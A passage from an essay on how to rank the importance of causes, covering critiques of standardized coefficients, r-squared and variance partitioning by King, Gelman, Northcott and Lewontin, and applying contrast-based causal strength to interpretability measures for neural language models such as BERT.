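This gives 0.37 for $a$ and 0.93 for $b$. In *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, the epidemiologists Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) rejected such numbers as measures of effect. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, the political scientist King (1986) made a similar case with a regression about fruit. Each apple eaten per week lowers a person's yearly visits to the doctor by 1.5, and each orange lowers them by 0.25. An apple therefore prevents more visits than an orange. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange costs 5 cents, a dollar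 buys two apples, which prevent three visits, or 20 oranges, which prevent five.

King accepts both comparisons because each has a common unit, a piece of fruit or a dollar. The regression also includes the person's rating, from 1 to 10, of how beneficial doctors are, with a coefficient of 2. King argues that this rating and apples have no common unit, and that dividing by standard deviations can't create one because it adds no information about how the two compare.

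Standardizing also mixes the strength of a relationship with the spread of the data. King starts with three observations, $x = (2, 4, 4)$ and $y = (5, 5, 6)$, which give a slope of 0.25 and a standardized coefficient of 0.50. King then adds a fourth observation, $x = 20$ and $y = 9.5$, which lies exactly on the fitted line, so the slope stays at 0.25. But the standardized coefficient rises to 0.98, only because $x$ now varies more.

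King allows some exceptions. Economists routinely use the inflation rate instead of the raw price index, and the standard deviation may be the natural unit for some psychological scales. In *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (1991), he accepted that Robert Luskin had appropriately qualified several of King's earlier points and shown how to get some useful information from standardized coefficients.

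### A qualified defense

Raw coefficients are hardly neutral either, because they depend on the unit of measurement. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) cites a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height. The coefficient is 0.024 if height is in inches, 0.00096 in millimeters and 1,549 in miles. Gelman recommends dividing numeric variables by two standard deviations as a default, which makes their scale comparable to that of yes-or-no variables. A yes-or-no variable with equal shares has a standard deviation of 0.5, so moving from "no" to "yes" is a change of two standard deviations.

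In a regression predicting which American party 989 people identified with, the coefficient was −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for parents' party. After rescaling, the coefficient for being Black was still −0.98, but the one for parents' party was 1.66. The original ranking was based on comparing the full difference between Black respondents and everyone else with a single step on a scale of parents' party loyalty.

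Gelman doesn't claim that this identifies the more important cause, and he concedes that it leaves problems of causality, comparison between datasets and conditioning unsolved. Conditioning is a problem because a coefficient describes a change in one variable with the others held fixed, while the standard deviation describes how much that variable varies when the others vary too. Suppose the regression for $y$ also includes a variable $c$ that has a correlation of 0.95 with $b$ and none with $a$. With $c$ fixed, the standard deviation of $b$ is only about 0.31, so a typical change in $b$ adds 0.16 to $y$. This is less than the 0.20 from $a$, so the ranking per standard deviation reverses.

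Gelman's default is therefore a good way to read a table of coefficients, but the objections to ranking causes by those coefficients still apply.

### Levels and variation

*Pearson's Wrong Turning* (Northcott 2005) extends the criticism to $r^2$, the share of the outcome's variance associated with a cause. In its example, two teams of footballers kick a ball with the same five strengths, one team on a gusty mountain pass and the other on a prairie with a steady breeze. The ball's acceleration is the sum of the effects of the kick and the wind.

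| | Mountain | Prairie |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of kicks | 12 | 12 |
| Average contribution of wind | 15 | 15 |
| Variance of wind | 50 | 2 |
| $r^2$ for kicks | 0.143 | 0.891 |
| $r^2$ for wind | 0.691 | 0.018 |

The wind contributes slightly more than the kicks in both places, but $r^2$ ranks the wind higher on the mountain and the kicks higher on the prairie. Swapping the teams would change nothing, because they kick identically.

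Northcott concludes that researchers should stop measuring causal strength with $r^2$. That is right for anyone who wants to know how much acceleration the kicks produce. But why some balls on the mountain accelerated more than others is a different question, and the answer is mostly the wind. The same two questions apply to language models. A feature with the same value in every sentence may be essential to the model's predictions, but it can't explain why the predictions differ from one sentence to another.

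### When causes interact

So far each cause has added its own amount to the output. Suppose instead that $y = ab$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The output is 6, and setting either cause to zero reduces it to 0. Each cause therefore accounts for all 6, and the two amounts add up to 12, twice the output.

The geneticist Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that interacting causes have no individual shares. If two people lay bricks, we can count each person's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The Shapley value would split the 6 equally because of its symmetry axiom, but nothing in the equation requires an equal split.

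Biologists usually avoid the problem by dividing up the variance of the outcome instead of the outcome itself. Lewontin objects that the result describes one population and not the causal relationship. The equation $y = ab$ shows why. If $a$ and $b$ are independent, with means $m_a$ and $m_b$ and standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = m_b^2 s_a^2 + m_a^2 s_b^2 + s_a^2 s_b^2 .$$

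The part of the variance due to $a$ depends on the mean of $b$. When both standard deviations are 0.2, the mean of $a$ is 1 and the mean of $b$ is 2, $a$ gets 79% of the variance and $b$ gets 20%. Lowering the mean of $b$ to 0.5, with the equation and both standard deviations unchanged, reverses the ranking, so that $a$ gets 19% and $b$ gets 78%.

Holding $b$ fixed can increase the variance of $y$, so the part of the variance due to $b$ is not the amount that would disappear if $b$ stopped varying. In the population where $b$ averages 2, for example, holding it at 3 raises the variance of $y$ from 0.20 to 0.36. Lewontin gives similar examples with genes and temperature.

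Lewontin makes an exception for causes whose effects add up, since changing one then has the same effect whatever the other is. Even then, each cause's share of the variance depends on which values are compared. In Northcott's *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), three fertilizers produce corn averaging 140, 110 and 80 cm, while three plant strains average 115, 110 and 105 cm. The sums of squares are 5,400 for fertilizer and 150 for strain. If the average heights for the three fertilizers were 1 cm apart, fertilizer's sum of squares would be 6, and strain would have the larger share.

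### What the contrast decides

Northcott's alternative is to define a cause's strength by a comparison:

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W) .$$

Here $C_1$ is the cause's actual value, $C_0$ is an alternative value called the contrast, $W$ is everything else, held constant, and $E$ is the level of the effect. Suppose Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done so if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot changes whether Moriarty dies if the contrast is nobody shooting, but not if the contrast is Watson shooting instead.

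This definition still works when causes interact. *Weighted Explanations in History* (Northcott 2008) puts the probability of a Nazi government at 0.8 given mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism. With invented figures, that probability falls to 0.1 without the unemployment, 0.2 without the charisma and 0.3 without the anti-Semitism, so the strengths are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. They add up to 1.8, so they can't be shares of 0.8, but they still rank the causes.

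If removing either cause eliminates the effect, as with $y = ab$, comparing each cause with its absence gives a tie. Smaller changes can break the tie. Speech requires both a brain and vocal cords, so neither matters more in general. But Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, points out that a hoarse throat may reduce someone's speech slightly, while a major stroke may reduce it enormously. The brain ranks first here because a healthy brain is compared with one after a major stroke, while healthy vocal cords are compared with hoarse ones. If the alternatives were a mild headache and the loss of the vocal cords, the order would reverse.

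The effect must also be contrasted with a specific alternative. Northcott imagines a government with 30 possible policies, five of them radical. The threat that investors will withdraw their money rules out the radical ones, and a minister picks one of the 25 conventional ones. The threat explains why the government chose this policy instead of a radical one, while the minister's choice explains why it chose this policy instead of another conventional one.

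The same happens when BERT fills the blank in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". Grammatical number explains why it predicts "is" instead of "are", while part of speech explains why it predicts "is" instead of "table". Measuring the logit difference between "is" and "are" therefore favors number even before we choose the size of an edit.

### The argument against a single ranking

These cases support a general argument:

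1. A cause's importance is relative to a contrast.
2. To rank two causes, we need contrasts of equal size, and therefore a common measure of size.
3. The causal structure, meaning the equations that link causes to effects, doesn't supply such a measure.

It follows that the causal structure alone doesn't determine which cause matters more.

Many causes have no clear absence, so the first premise can't be resisted by saying that absence is always the right contrast. A plant has to have some genotype, a room some temperature, and a word in a sentence some part of speech. Where absence is possible, using it as the contrast gives a definite answer, though the answer may be a tie.

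Northcott rejects the second premise. Suppose a man calls his dog and, at the same moment, a gust of wind blows the dog toward him. We can't equate an amount of calling with an amount of wind, but we can still compare how far the dog would have moved without the call with how far it would have moved without the gust. Conversely, a common unit doesn't guarantee a useful comparison. Two lightning bolts may have different energies, but if a chemical reaction requires both, each makes the same difference to whether it happens.

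This objection succeeds for two particular changes, such as erasing number and erasing part of speech from BERT, because it is a fact which one lowers accuracy more. The objection doesn't support the broader claim that wind moves dogs more than calling does. A stronger gust or a quieter call could reverse the result, so that claim requires a way to decide which gusts to compare with which calls. The second premise is therefore true of general rankings of causes, but not of comparisons between two specified changes.

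The third premise is the most secure. If we measure $a$ in units a tenth as large, so that $a' = 10a$, the equation becomes $y = 0.2a' + 0.5b$. Every prediction is the same, but $b$ now has the larger effect per unit. Some rankings do not depend on the units. A cause that has no effect under an intervention of any size ranks below one that has some effect, and a cause may also rank first under every contrast that anyone has a reason to consider.

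Northcott stresses that a relative answer can still be objective. A compass bearing depends on where we measure it from, but once we fix the starting point, the bearing is a matter of fact. Similarly, there is a fact about how strong a cause is once we fix the effect, the contrast and the background conditions.

### What could supply the measure

**Natural variation** is one possible standard. Comparing the effects of typical changes makes sense for explaining differences that actually occur, but the results apply only to the population in which the variation was measured. Lewontin notes that a trait can have a heritability of 1, meaning that all its variation is genetic, and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. To predict the effects of interventions, he recommends studying the norm of reaction, which gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment.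 Studying it is much like measuring dose-response curves under many background conditions.

**The cost of intervening** is another basis for comparison. If a one-unit change in $a$ costs three times as much as one in $b$, $a$ adds 0.67 to $y$ per unit of cost and $b$ adds 0.5. If it costs ten times as much, $a$ adds only 0.2, less than $b$. Cost is useful for deciding what to change, but it depends on the means available. If oranges became as expensive as apples, apples would improve health more per dollar, although neither fruit's effect on health had changed.

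**The purpose of the inquiry** can determine which of these measures to use. Someone explaining past differences has a reason to use natural variation, and someone planning a change has a reason to use cost. Two researchers with different purposes can then give opposite rankings without disagreeing about the facts. But a purpose may not settle the measure, since someone who wants to make people healthier could count either the patient's costs or the clinic's. Some purposes may not require a ranking. King thinks researchers usually need to know only whether a variable still matters after they control for the alternatives. Elazar and colleagues used their random controls in a similar way.

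The corrections for neural networks rely on the same candidates:

| Correction | What supplies the measure |
|---|---|
| Effect per standard deviation of a concept's readout; controls matched on variance | Natural variation in the activations |
| Effect per bit of label entropy; swaps weighted by how common the values are | Natural variation in the text |
| Equal disturbance of neutral text; equal capability loss | Cost |
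| Subtracting the damage from random removal | Cost, with general damage as the price of the edit |
| Complete erasure; swapping one value for another | Purpose: what the model would do without the concept, or with another value |
| Effect per direction, per class or per unit of vector length | None, unless someone has a reason to care about that unit |

Dividing a concept's effect by the number of directions changed makes sense only if something limits how many directions can be changed. For example, an engineer who can change only ten directions in a model should care about the effect per direction.
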